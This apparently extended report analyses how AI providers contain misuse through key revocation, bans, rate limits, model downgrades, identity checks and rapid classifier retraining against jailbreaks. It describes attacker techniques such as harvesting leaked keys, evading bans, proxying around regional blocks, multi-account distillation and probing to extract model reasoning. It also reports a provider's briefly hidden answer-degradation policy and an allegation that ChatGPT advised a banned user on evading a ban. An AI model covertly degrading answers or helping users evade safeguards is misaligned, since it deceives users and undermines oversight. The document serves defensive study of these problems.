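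Attackers who have been inside an organisation's systems may also have created new keys. Anthropic found that ShinyHunters affiliates made new cloud keys, developer keys and forged sessions in victims' accounts so that they would keep their access even if the victims changed their credentials. Cancelling only the key the owner reported missing would leave these in place. Cancelling every key created since the break-in is more thorough but causes more disruption.

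A theft may involve keys from several providers. In one case, a Russian-speaking criminal tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over its credentials, which included keys from more than one AI company. Each provider could cancel only its own key, and only the vendor could cancel them all.

### Keys in public code and in malware

Anthropic says the stolen access that fraudulent resellers depend on comes most often from customers who mistakenly leave keys in public code, mobile apps, software containers, websites and chatbots.

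Criminals search these places on a large scale. One ShinyHunters affiliate used ten rented cloud machines to download 1.8 million Android apps, take them apart and search them for secrets. The system tested what it found and sent working credentials to a Telegram group in real time. A customer who accidentally publishes a key and notices the next morning is therefore probably too late to keep criminals from getting it.

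API keys leaked in public code are a good case for automatic revocation. Keys are long random strings, often with a recognisable beginning, so a program can search newly published code for them and ask the issuing company to cancel any that are real. Nobody has to judge whether the owner is guilty, because a key that anyone can read is unsafe whoever holds it. The provider can decide in advance to revoke all such keys, so detection is the only slow step. Revocation interrupts the owner's access, but that would happen anyway as soon as somebody noticed the leak.

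Searching only public code would miss many exposed keys, since the affiliate looked in apps and the activist looked in containers. Providers could search those places too. The affiliate used ten machines, which suggests that a large AI company could afford a similar search. Unlike a thief, the company can also check a suspected key against its own records without sending a request.

Malware can contain a key that lets it call a hosted model from the victim's computer, for example to write new commands while running. If every copy uses the same key, the provider can cut off their access to the model by revoking that key. Security researchers can help by extracting the key from a sample and reporting it, as they might report the address of a server that controls infected machines.

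Revoking the key would not remove the malware from infected computers, and any function that doesn't depend on the model would keep working. The malware's author could also include several keys, have the program fetch a new one from a server, or use a model that runs locally. If the key was stolen, the provider would again be cutting off an innocent customer. The case for acting immediately is especially strong with malware, because each new infection can add a victim.

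### What banned users do next

Providers usually report that they banned someone, but they less often report what that person did next. One reason is that a person who returns unnoticed is not recorded as a returning user. Another is that the provider can no longer see the operation after a ban.

OpenAI's February report describes an operation that changed tactics after a refusal, before OpenAI banned the account. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the politician who became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report, which showed that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's other reports described hundreds of staff and the use of open Chinese models on local computers. OpenAI eventually banned the account, but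 losing access to ChatGPT does little to hinder an organisation with these resources.

The case is also relevant to when a provider should ban an account. The account stayed open for at least two weeks after the refused request, during which its user gave OpenAI a description of the campaign that investigators could compare with posts on social media. An immediate ban would have deprived them of that description and would not have prevented the campaign. The campaign had little effect, with no more than four views on each video OpenAI found.

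The same report describes another account, likely from Russia, that produced articles praising Russia's role in Africa. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from Meta, which banned the operation's Facebook pages. OpenAI's ban took away one tool, but the user was already trying others and had asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini. The ban also could not withdraw what the operation had already published, including 53 online articles that OpenAI found under the name of a scholar who apparently does not exist.

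In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) announced bans on two clusters of accounts that likely originated in China. One had generated complaints about the effect of data centres on American electricity bills, and the other had attacked US tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI does not allow access from China, so the users had already got round one restriction by using VPNs. Users in one cluster had also asked ChatGPT to edit a work report on running fake Facebook accounts, and the report recommended keeping backup accounts ready. OpenAI does not report whether they had backup ChatGPT accounts, but people who prepare for bans on Facebook can be expected to do the same on ChatGPT.

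A ban in August had similar limits. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted a supposed think tank in Israel. The think tank's website carried copied academic work and an index that rated Russia's "sovereignty" favourably. OpenAI could close the ChatGPT accounts, but it did not control the website, which was at the centre of the operation.

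In these cases, a banned person who already uses a rival's model that is good enough for the task still has equivalent access, so the return time is effectively zero even if they never come back to the original provider. A ban works best against people who need something that only one provider offers.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account

In the best-known failure of a ban, the user came back to the same provider. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Later that month, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that the company had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after an automated system flagged it and a human reviewed it. OpenAI had decided at the time that the case did not meet its threshold for telling the police.

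The shooter then used a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who open new accounts, but according to O'Leary the company discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public. It gave the account to the police and promised to improve the system, with priority for the most dangerous offenders.

OpenAI says the shooter evaded its safeguards to open a second account, but victims and their families, who are suing the company, argue that the shooter only had to follow its advice. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) reports one lawsuit's claim that an OpenAI help page told users with deactivated accounts how to register again "immediately" with another email address. According to Futurism, the lawsuits also cite advice that users could reuse the same address after 30 days.

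If the lawsuits quote this advice correctly, it would make sense for someone who had closed an account by accident, but little sense for someone OpenAI had banned over violent content. A provider could easily give different instructions in the two cases, which would be simpler than recognising a determined person under a false name.

The return time could have been anything from minutes to almost eight months. When Mother Jones published its article in April, the second account's contents and dates of use were not public, and OpenAI had declined to answer questions about the account. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reported in September that the company maintains it did not know of the account before the attack.

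MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) summarises a later Mother Jones investigation, which alleges that ChatGPT itself gave the shooter tips on avoiding another ban. This allegation is harder to assess. The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) points out that the investigation does not disclose its sources, and the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. If the allegation is true, OpenAI missed a valuable signal, because a user who asks how to avoid a second ban has admitted to a first one, and a classifier could flag the question as it arrives.

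### How much access repeated bans remove

The earlier formula, T / (T + R), gives the share of time that people who keep returning have access. If each account lasts ten days (T) and takes one day to replace (R), they have access 91% of the time. If the provider reduces T to two hours, the share falls to about 8%.

A provider can achieve a reduction like this by using what it learned from the first ban. The Bangladeshi operator's software requested the same batch every time: 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic expects the operator to open new accounts and has built detections around such patterns. The first account may survive for weeks before anyone knows what to look for, but a later one may be caught as soon as it sends a familiar request.

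The formula assumes that the person has one account at a time, and this operator rotated through 29. Suppose someone runs n accounts at once and the provider finds each one independently. Each account is out of service for a share R / (T + R) of the time, so the chance that at least one is working is:

1 − (R / (T + R))ⁿ

With T at two hours and R at one day, a single account gives the operator access 8% of the time, but 29 accounts give access 90% of the time. The provider would barely inconvenience the operator, even though it detected every account within two hours. If the provider can link the accounts and close them together, the operator's access falls back to 8% of the time. This is the main argument for cluster bans, and it applies equally to the networks of accounts that companies use to copy a rival's model.

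Stolen keys need a different calculation, because a thief with a stock of working keys can switch to the next one instantly. To keep uninterrupted access, the thief only has to find new keys as fast as the old ones stop working. That means three keys a month if each lasts ten days, or twelve a day if each lasts two hours. The provider can therefore disrupt such a thief's access by cancelling keys faster or by reducing the number that customers leave in public.

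Faster bans also make misuse more expensive, even if the banned user always returns. Suppose a replacement account costs $10 in fees, phone numbers and effort. Access costs about four cents an hour if the account lasts ten days, but $5 an hour if it lasts two hours. That increase could put a commercial spammer out of business, though a state agency would hardly notice it.

This arithmetic is of little help when a single conversation can contribute to irreversible harm. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the relevant question was whether the shooter had any access at all while planning the attack, and a share of 8% might have been more than enough.

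### Mistaken bans

The faster a provider bans accounts, the more innocent people it is likely to ban. Suppose a service has a million accounts, of which 100 belong to serious wrongdoers. An automated system catches 99% of the wrongdoers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 99 guilty accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones, so if the provider bans every flagged account, roughly ten out of eleven bans will be mistakes. This happens because there are so many more innocent customers than guilty ones that even a tiny error rate produces more mistaken bans than correct ones.

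Human review reduces wrongful bans. If reviewers clear 95% of the innocent accounts and confirm 95% of the guilty ones, the provider bans about 94 wrongdoers and 50 innocent customers. It also releases about five wrongdoers whom the automated system had caught.

A lawsuit against OpenAI alleges an error of this last kind. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, the complaint states that OpenAI's automated system deactivated a man's account in August 2025 under the label "Mass Casualty Weapons". The next day, a safety team member reviewed the account, which contained the names of people he was targeting, and decided that the suspension was a mistake. The man allegedly then used ChatGPT to produce false clinical reports about his former girlfriend, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. A San Francisco County judge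 later ordered the account to stay blocked.

The allegation also gives a reason to read appeal statistics cautiously. The number of reversed bans is only a rough guide to how many bans were wrong, because it leaves out innocent customers who never appealed and includes any guilty ones who persuaded the provider to reinstate them. Providers could learn more by giving a random sample of both upheld and reversed bans to a second reviewer who does not know the original decision.

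A mistaken ban does more harm when it covers a whole organisation. Banning an organisation over one employee's misuse or one stolen key could stop the work of hundreds of colleagues and break a product that thousands of other people use. A three-day appeal is an annoyance to someone who uses a chatbot for recipes, but it could lose a small software company its customers. Where the provider can identify the responsible user or key, it can suspend that first and give the organisation a few hours to explain. If the organisation itself is running the attack, the delay gives it more time to continue, so the provider needs some evidence of who is responsible before offering those hours.

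## Limiting, downgrading and verifying access

A provider that lacks the evidence for a ban can still make an account less useful to a wrongdoer. It can slow the account down, take away a feature, answer risky requests with a weaker model or ask the user to prove who they are. These measures usually harm an innocent customer less than a ban would, so the provider can use them on weaker evidence, but they let some of the misuse continue.

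### Caps on requests and tokens

Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes three caps per minute on how many requests a customer may send, how many tokens (short pieces of text) a class of models may read for that customer, and how many tokens it may write. A customer who exceeds a cap receives an error and has to wait. New customers start with low limits, partly to prevent fraud, and Anthropic raises those limits automatically as the customers build up a history.

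The caps use a method called a token bucket. Each request draws from the bucket, which refills at a steady rate until it is full. If a bucket holds B requests and refills at r per minute, a customer can send at most B + rt requests in t minutes. A small bucket prevents bursts. For example, Anthropic may enforce a limit of 60 requests per minute as one per second. The company also limits sharp increases in an organisation's usage. This could slow a thief who suddenly multiplies the traffic on a stolen key, but not one who stays close to the owner's normal volume.

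A concurrency limit caps how many requests a customer can have in progress at once. If the limit is ten and each request takes 30 seconds, the customer can complete at most 20 per minute. The limit mainly hinders people who run many AI agents in parallel, whether they are attacking several networks or writing ordinary software.

A lower cap can take effect quickly because the gateway checks the cap on every request and the model does not change. As a rough guide, OpenAI tells API customers to allow up to about 15 minutes for a change to a project's access to its cybersecurity programme to take effect.

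### Distillation campaigns that stay under the caps

In distillation, a developer trains one model on another model's answers. Companies often do this to make smaller versions of their own models, but Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI companies of covertly doing it to Claude in 2026. The damage depends on how many answers are collected, so a rate limit could reduce it, but the companies spread their requests over so many accounts that each sent relatively few.

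| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | Peak day | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | Ten days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | Ten days | Under 6 |

The Zhipu average assumes that all of this traffic went through the 273 accounts.

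On Alibaba's busiest day, 3,000,000 exchanges divided by 3,500 accounts gives about 860 each, or one every 100 seconds. An example in Anthropic's *Rate Limits API* shows one part of a customer's organisation with a limit of 1,000 requests per minute. At that rate, an account could send its day's share in under a minute. Moonshot's accounts averaged about one request every four hours. Some accounts were probably much busier than average, but a limit of 1,000 requests per minute would be very unlikely to catch them.

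A much lower cap would mostly hurt honest customers. To halve Alibaba's peak traffic, Anthropic would have had to limit each account to about 430 requests a day. A programmer could exceed that with a single agent, because the agent sends a request for every step, while Alibaba could have restored its volume by doubling its number of accounts. Halving Moonshot's traffic would have required a cap of about three requests a day, which is too few for almost anyone.

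A limit on a linked group works better because new accounts do not raise it, as long as the provider recognises them as part of the group. If Anthropic had linked all 3,500 Alibaba accounts and given them a joint limit of 30,000 requests a day, it would have cut their peak traffic by 99%. If it had linked only 80% of them, the rest could still have sent 600,000 requests a day. Finding the remaining accounts would help far more than lowering the joint limit. The limit also has to suit the campaign. Moonshot's network sent only about 30,000 requests a day in total, so the same limit would not have slowed it.

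Linking the accounts is difficult when their requests come from real people. Moonshot forwarded its customers' questions to Claude while the customers believed they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi. Xiaomi replayed its users' conversations and coding sessions. Such requests look unrelated because many different people wrote them, so Anthropic also looks for irregular activity and for metadata that points to a proxy service, a reseller that relays other people's requests.

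After Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba replaced it with a second. The first pool used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards to hide who was behind it. Anthropic now tries to attribute a whole network to an organisation before acting, and such disguises make this harder. Several companies may also use the same resellers, which complicates attribution further. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

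A joint limit could help while investigators work this out, because the provider only needs to know that the accounts belong together, not which company is behind them. It could also make the harvest too slow to be worth doing. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba from May to July. At a tenth of that speed, the same harvest would have taken two and a half years, and the copied models would have been badly out of date by then.

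Anthropic also tries to make distillation more expensive by charging for some blocked requests, including attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. The charge is unlikely to deter a large company. One lab tested more than 12,000 different requests to see which would reveal the reasoning. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 12,000 blocked requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost $120.

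### Withdrawing a feature or blocking a region

A provider can remove the feature that attackers rely on and leave the rest of the model alone. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from altering earlier parts of a conversation, because attackers often did so to expose Claude's reasoning. The restriction exempts established customers, whose software may need to make such edits, but a thief with one of their keys can still make them.

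Regional blocks are just as narrow in theory, but users can evade them. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, yet users there can route their traffic through another country. In May 2026, Anthropic discovered that a bird flu researcher outside the US had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude through a rented American server, using a privacy-focused email service and an automatically generated username. Another account, used to write a grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox, belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

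Regional restrictions are still useful after detection because they give the provider a clear reason to ban someone. Anthropic's biology classifier mostly let through two cases of toxin research, but the company banned the researchers' accounts for evading the restrictions, so it did not have to prove that they intended harm. The restrictions also deny access to honest scientists in the same countries.

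### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes downgrading that applies to single requests. When classifiers flag a request to Fable 5 as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. At launch in June, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Later that month, Anthropic tightened the cybersecurity classifier and acknowledged that it would flag more harmless coding and debugging requests. As of autumn 2026, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Opus 4.8 still handles flagged cybersecurity requests, but flagged biology requests go to the newer Opus 5.

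When classifiers flag a request, Claude's apps automatically switch the conversation to a weaker model and notify the user. The conversation stays on that model until the user changes it back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. The classifiers also check files and search results that the model reads, so a user may trigger a downgrade without typing anything suspicious.

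API customers have to set up the fallback themselves, and until they do, a flagged request ends in a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, customers can name up to three weaker models or let Anthropic choose one. After a downgrade, the API sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. Anthropic keeps the default choices on its own servers, so it can change them during an incident without waiting for customers to update their software. The weaker model has its own rate limit, and if a customer has already reached it, the flagged request ends in a refusal.

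A downgrade reduces the danger more when the gap in capability between the two models is larger. The bird flu researcher used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic attributes this to the stronger safeguards on its better models and judges that Claude gave mainly clerical help. In the case of the Amazon researchers, whose requests led to the June suspension, a downgrade to Opus 4.8 would have made little difference because that model could find the same flaws.

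Switching users to a weaker model is an especially poor defence against distillation, because the weaker model's answers are also worth stealing. Alibaba's campaign targeted Opus 4.6 and 4.7, not Fable. On Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic therefore blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning instead of passing them to another model. Determined users may also switch models themselves. Zhipu gave up on extracting Fable's cybersecurity abilities and moved to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because its staff thought the safeguards on those models were weaker.

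A provider could also make the answers worse without telling the user. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with such a policy for requests about developing advanced language models. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation and the apology it made two days after the launch. Anthropic had reasoned that it could ship a hidden safeguard quickly with very few false positives, while a visible one would take longer to make robust because attackers can probe it. After an outcry, it switched to the same visible fallback that it used for cybersecurity. The apology was warranted, because a researcher who receives a deliberately poor answer may build on it for weeks, whereas a refusal would let them look for help elsewhere.

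### How OpenAI restricts flagged users

OpenAI has used a similar downgrade in Codex, its coding agent. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a practitioner's guide from April, describes how the company sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, which has weaker cybersecurity skills. After repeated flags, it sent all of the account's requests to that model until the restriction expired or the user passed vetting. Codex told users about the switch, but many developers complained that ordinary work had triggered it. Downgrading a whole account is harder to evade than downgrading single requests, because rewording the next request does not help, but a few false positives can degrade all of a programmer's work.

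With GPT-5.6, OpenAI relied more on delay. An extra automated check held up flagged answers, and the user could wait or retry with a faster but less capable model. If an account had many flagged requests, the check could apply to everything it sent to the stronger GPT-5.6 models. A later version of OpenAI's help page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, still describes the delay but no longer mentions the option to retry. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra so that OpenAI can make the model refuse more for users it considers high-risk, which avoids the need for a second model.

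OpenAI can temporarily suspend an API customer's access to a model, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*. Customers who need access back before a seven-day period ends can appeal. If a business labels each end user with an identifier, OpenAI may suspend only the user responsible, after human review and warnings. Otherwise it may suspend the whole organisation.

For GPT-5, OpenAI describes a slower procedure for organisations that repeatedly send high-risk requests. It emails them a warning and withdraws access if the requests continue, usually after seven days. A week gives a business time to find the customer responsible, but it is far too long during a live intrusion. In that case, OpenAI's ability to delay a suspicious user's answers while it checks them matters more. OpenAI can also block an end user completely, but it warns businesses that it currently cannot unblock that user's identifier.

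### Proof of identity

The US government's June order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An ordinary identity check might not have helped, since a driving licence usually proves identity but not citizenship.

Anthropic now requires such checks in some situations, for instance when an account shows signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that fail. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual shows a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card to the camera and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic rejects scans and digital identity cards, but users can try again if a photo is blurred. TechRadar reported in April 2026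 that Anthropic says the process typically takes less than five minutes.

At five minutes each, passing identity checks for Moonshot's 5,380 accounts would take about 450 hours, which a large company could easily manage. Finding thousands of identity documents and people with matching faces would be harder. But an identity check doesn't stop someone from using a stolen key if its owner has already passed the check, and a verified customer can still resell access.

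Critics object to the data the checks collect. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* points out that Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy covers templates of facial geometry, which the law in Illinois and some other places treats as biometric data. People whose facial data leaks can't replace it as they would a password. The article also reports users' worries about Persona, which runs the checks, after an earlier exposure of identity images in another context.

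Anthropic replies that Persona holds the documents and selfies in encrypted form, and that Anthropic does not copy them, train models on them or use them for marketing. Anthropic's staff can view the records when necessary, such as during an appeal, and it may have to disclose them in response to a valid legal demand. These promises limit what Anthropic does with the data, but they can't rule out a breach at Persona. They also don't help someone who has no accepted document, or a dissident who has good reason not to leave a record of their identity anywhere.

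### Vetted access for security work

Security professionals often need a model to do the same tasks that attackers ask for, such as analysing malware or testing whether a flaw is exploitable. Vetted-access programmes relax the safeguards for people the provider has checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers three levels: Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Individuals can apply only for the first, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organisation that seeks the third. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives governments, healthcare providers, telecommunications companies and other priority defenders early access to Google's advanced models.

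OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two levels, Blue and Red. Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key for login. At Anthropic's Defense Access level, API keys expire every seven days until December 15, 2026, after which users must stop using API keys altogether. These limits make sense because a key with relaxed safeguards would be especially valuable to a thief.

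Approval can take minutes or more than a week. In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* set a target of two business days for a decision. The target rose to seven in October, when the company introduced the three levels, and customers who use Mythos through a cloud platform wait about five business days more. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom the programme approved about three hours after being blocked by Anthropic's safeguards. Security staff cannot count on such a quick decision, and they cannot wait a week during an attack like the July break-in at Hugging Face, so they need to apply before they have an emergency.

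The programmes also exclude some people who do legitimate work. Daybreak is not available in every region. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police, because they might pass the capabilities on or use them for something else. It also considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over access. These concerns are reasonable, but a capable defender may be turned away because of its location or customers. Anthropic acknowledged in July that it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake, and it offers an appeal.

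Two companies can reach opposite conclusions about the same person. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher reports that Anthropic approved them instantly, while OpenAI rejected them even though they had passed its identity check. Approved users can also lose access without doing anything wrong. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue after discovering a fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access. One user in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) reports losing access on August 19 in the middle of work, after which the verification page listed the account as ineligible. OpenAI's support staff can't override such a decision.

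## Updating classifiers and system prompts

When many customers use the same jailbreak, banning them one at a time is slow. The provider can instead try to block the technique for everyone, usually by updating its classifiers or editing the system prompt rather than changing the model itself.

### Why a classifier can change on its own

A classifier is separate from the model it monitors, so the provider can replace it without changing the main model's parameters. Some classifiers are small language models that process the main model's input and output text. Others are probes, tiny networks that use the numbers the main model computes internally to produce a harm score. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with about 350,000 trainable parameters that monitors Beam, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter model.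 The researchers trained the probe without changing Beam.

A classifier is also easier to test than a retrained model. Retraining can change anything the main model does, so the provider would have to recheck its coding, translation and tone. A new classifier can make only two kinds of mistake, missing an attack or blocking a harmless request, and the provider can measure both.

Probes depend more on the main model than classifiers that read text do. Each probe is fitted to a particular model's internal activations and may not work on another version, so a provider that swaps the main model during an incident needs a matching probe ready.

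### Minutes, days or weeks

Most classifiers produce a score, and the provider blocks anything above a threshold. The threshold is a single number in a settings file, so changing it takes minutes. Alfano and colleagues tested their probe at two thresholds on 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless cybersecurity requests. Lowering the threshold raised the share of harmful requests the probe caught from 67.6% to 78.7%, but also raised the share of harmless requests it wrongly flagged from 2% to 5.7%.

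Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this its safety margin. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are meant to stop requests to write ransomware or develop exploits, and to allow debugging and secure coding. They also often block tasks in between, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, which Anthropic considers low-risk. Anthropic can widen the margin when it wants more confidence that nothing dangerous gets through.

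A system prompt is also quick to edit, but it gives the provider only loose control. The New York Times tested xAI's chatbot Grok and found, according to The Decoder, that by July 11, 2025, xAI's updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, but it still leaned left on social topics such as abortion. A prompt edit is an especially weak defence against jailbreaks, because many of them work by getting the model to disregard its instructions.

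The times below are rough estimates for a provider that already has the necessary tools and staff.

| Change | Time to prepare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Add a phrase or pattern to a blocklist | Minutes | Misses reworded attacks |
| Lower a classifier's threshold | Minutes | Blocks more harmless requests on every related topic |
| Edit the system prompt | Minutes | The model may not follow it |
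| Retrain a classifier on a new attack | Days | May miss a modified attack |
| Rewrite a classifier's rules and retrain it | Weeks | Too slow for an emergency |

In an emergency, a provider that checks traffic in two stages could also quickly send more of it to the second stage. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a probe decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. Passing on more cases takes more computing power, but it need not block many more harmless requests, because the language model still makes the final decision on those cases. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a production system in which the probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic, but the system refuses only 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 of the escalated exchanges.

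### An emergency update, step by step

The provider first has to reproduce the failure by running the reported technique many times against the live system and recording how often it works, because an attack that succeeds once in twenty tries can look harmless in a single test. Staff also need to find out which safeguard failed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes more than a dozen reports from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Some led OpenAI to retrain classifiers, but others required changes to the product or to policy enforcement. In some cases, harmful content could pass without triggering moderation, and a better classifier would not have helped if the content never reached it.

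Next, staff generate variants, because a classifier trained on one example may learn to recognise the topic or an odd phrase instead of the technique. A language model can write hundreds of requests that use the same technique for different harmful purposes. Staff keep some of these out of the training data to test the classifier.

The provider can then quickly add a temporary rule and begin retraining the classifier. The training data must also include harmless requests, particularly ones that resemble the attack. Without them, a classifier trained on a hundred malicious scripts may start to block scripts in general.

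Before release, staff measure how many of the reserved attacks the new classifier misses and how many harmless requests it blocks. Ordinary conversations alone are too easy a test, because a request for a recipe is unlikely to trigger a cybersecurity classifier, while a programmer's request for help fixing a login page might.

The provider can then run the classifier in shadow mode, where it scores real traffic but blocks nothing. Anthropic ran its system this way for a month, from December 2025 to January 2026. That would be far too long in an emergency, but a large service can learn a lot in an hour. If it handles 100 million requests a day and tests the new classifier on 1% of them, the classifier would score about 42,000 requests in an hour. Staff should see about 21 requests flagged for blocking if the true rate is 0.05%, and about 42 if it is 0.1%, which is a large enough difference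 to notice. The same hour may contain no attacks, so the provider still has to use its reserved examples to estimate how many attacks the classifier misses.

If the results look good, the provider turns on blocking for a small share of traffic and then for everyone. It can start with the accounts it already suspects, where blocking stops the most misuse per mistaken block. It should keep the old classifier ready so staff can restore it within minutes if customers' software starts to fail.

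### How much one example can teach a classifier

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment on how well this kind of update works when the defence has seen only a few successful jailbreaks. The researchers ran each of six families of known attacks against 100 harmful requests to produce examples for the defence to learn from. They then tested the defence on 100 other requests using the same technique, and on another 100 using a modified version it had not seen.

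They protected three language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, with an existing classifier that checked each input. A second language model turned the observed examples into as many as 1,000 variants per family. The researchers then compared five ways of using the variants:

- They had a language model write text patterns that match the attacks, and blocked any request that fit.
- They retrained the input classifier.
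- They trained a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts.
- They showed the input classifier the five most similar known attacks each time it judged a request.
- They added a protective instruction to the end of each user's request.

Retraining the input classifier worked best. With one example from each attack family, it cut the success rate of similar attacks by 99.6% and of modified attacks by 93.6%. Text patterns cut the success rate of similar attacks by more than 93%, but their effectiveness fell much more than the classifier's on modified ones. This supports using a pattern as a stopgap while a better classifier trains.

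When the researchers retrained the classifier on the original examples alone, about 12% of attacks still succeeded across the two kinds of test, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of variants. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped less consistently, although the strongest model led to about 40% fewer successful attacks than the weakest.

All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Retraining increased these refusals the least, partly because the researchers adjusted the threshold to keep refusals near their old level. They also suspect that training on WildChat conversations made the classifier better at recognising that kind of traffic. A provider whose classifier already recognises its customers' traffic well may not get the same benefit.

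*Rapid Response* measures speed by the number of attack examples a defence needs, not by the hours it takes. It also assumes that the provider can recognise a successful attack afterwards, and doing so may be the slowest part of a real incident. The modified attacks came from a fixed list, so the tests did not include attackers who study the new classifier to find its weaknesses. Peng and colleagues warn against relying on this approach where a single harmful answer can cause great damage.

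### Cheaper and more precise classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four systems for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The cost column gives the computing power each system needs, with the older design set at 100.

| System | Relative cost | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on input and output | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
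| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier that reads both sides of the exchange. The researchers compare its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% they cite for the original Constitutional Classifiers, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The new design therefore probably accounts for a small part of that improvement, and most of its benefit comes from using less compute and resisting attacks better. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness, after 30 hours of work, but no universal jailbreak.

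Cyberattack requests are harder to classify than weapons requests because they look so much like ordinary programming. Kramár and colleagues found that, for Google's Gemini models, a probe that referred about 8% of requests to a language model made fewer errors than the language model alone and cost roughly a fiftieth as much to run. Google has since put such probes into production.

The same work found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and that training on long prompts cost over ten times as much. The researchers designed new probes that worked better on long prompts, but their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the defence. A provider that trains a classifier on a short reported example in an emergency should therefore check whether it detects the same attack deep inside a long coding session.

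In November 2026, Alfano and colleagues reported better results on long sessions. Their probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in its main test, compared with 72.7% for a monitor built on Kimi K3, a general language model. The probe wrongly flagged 5.44% of the harmless conversations in that test, which were deliberately difficult, and 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. The general language models flagged at most 0.09% of the ordinary sessions.

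Running the probe on an extra processor slowed Beam's output by only 0.6%. When the probe shared a processor with Beam, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. But building the probe took more than a million labelled passages, and accuracy was still improving when the team ran out of data. During an incident, a provider could hardly build a probe from nothing, so it would have to extend one it already had.

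### How long real fixes took

Providers have published few times for fixes in production, and those they have published measure different things.

The best-known case is the jailbreak that led to the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks, in over 99% of cases, the technique Amazon's researchers had reported. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. It announced the fix on June 30, 18 days after the government's order, and restored access the next day.

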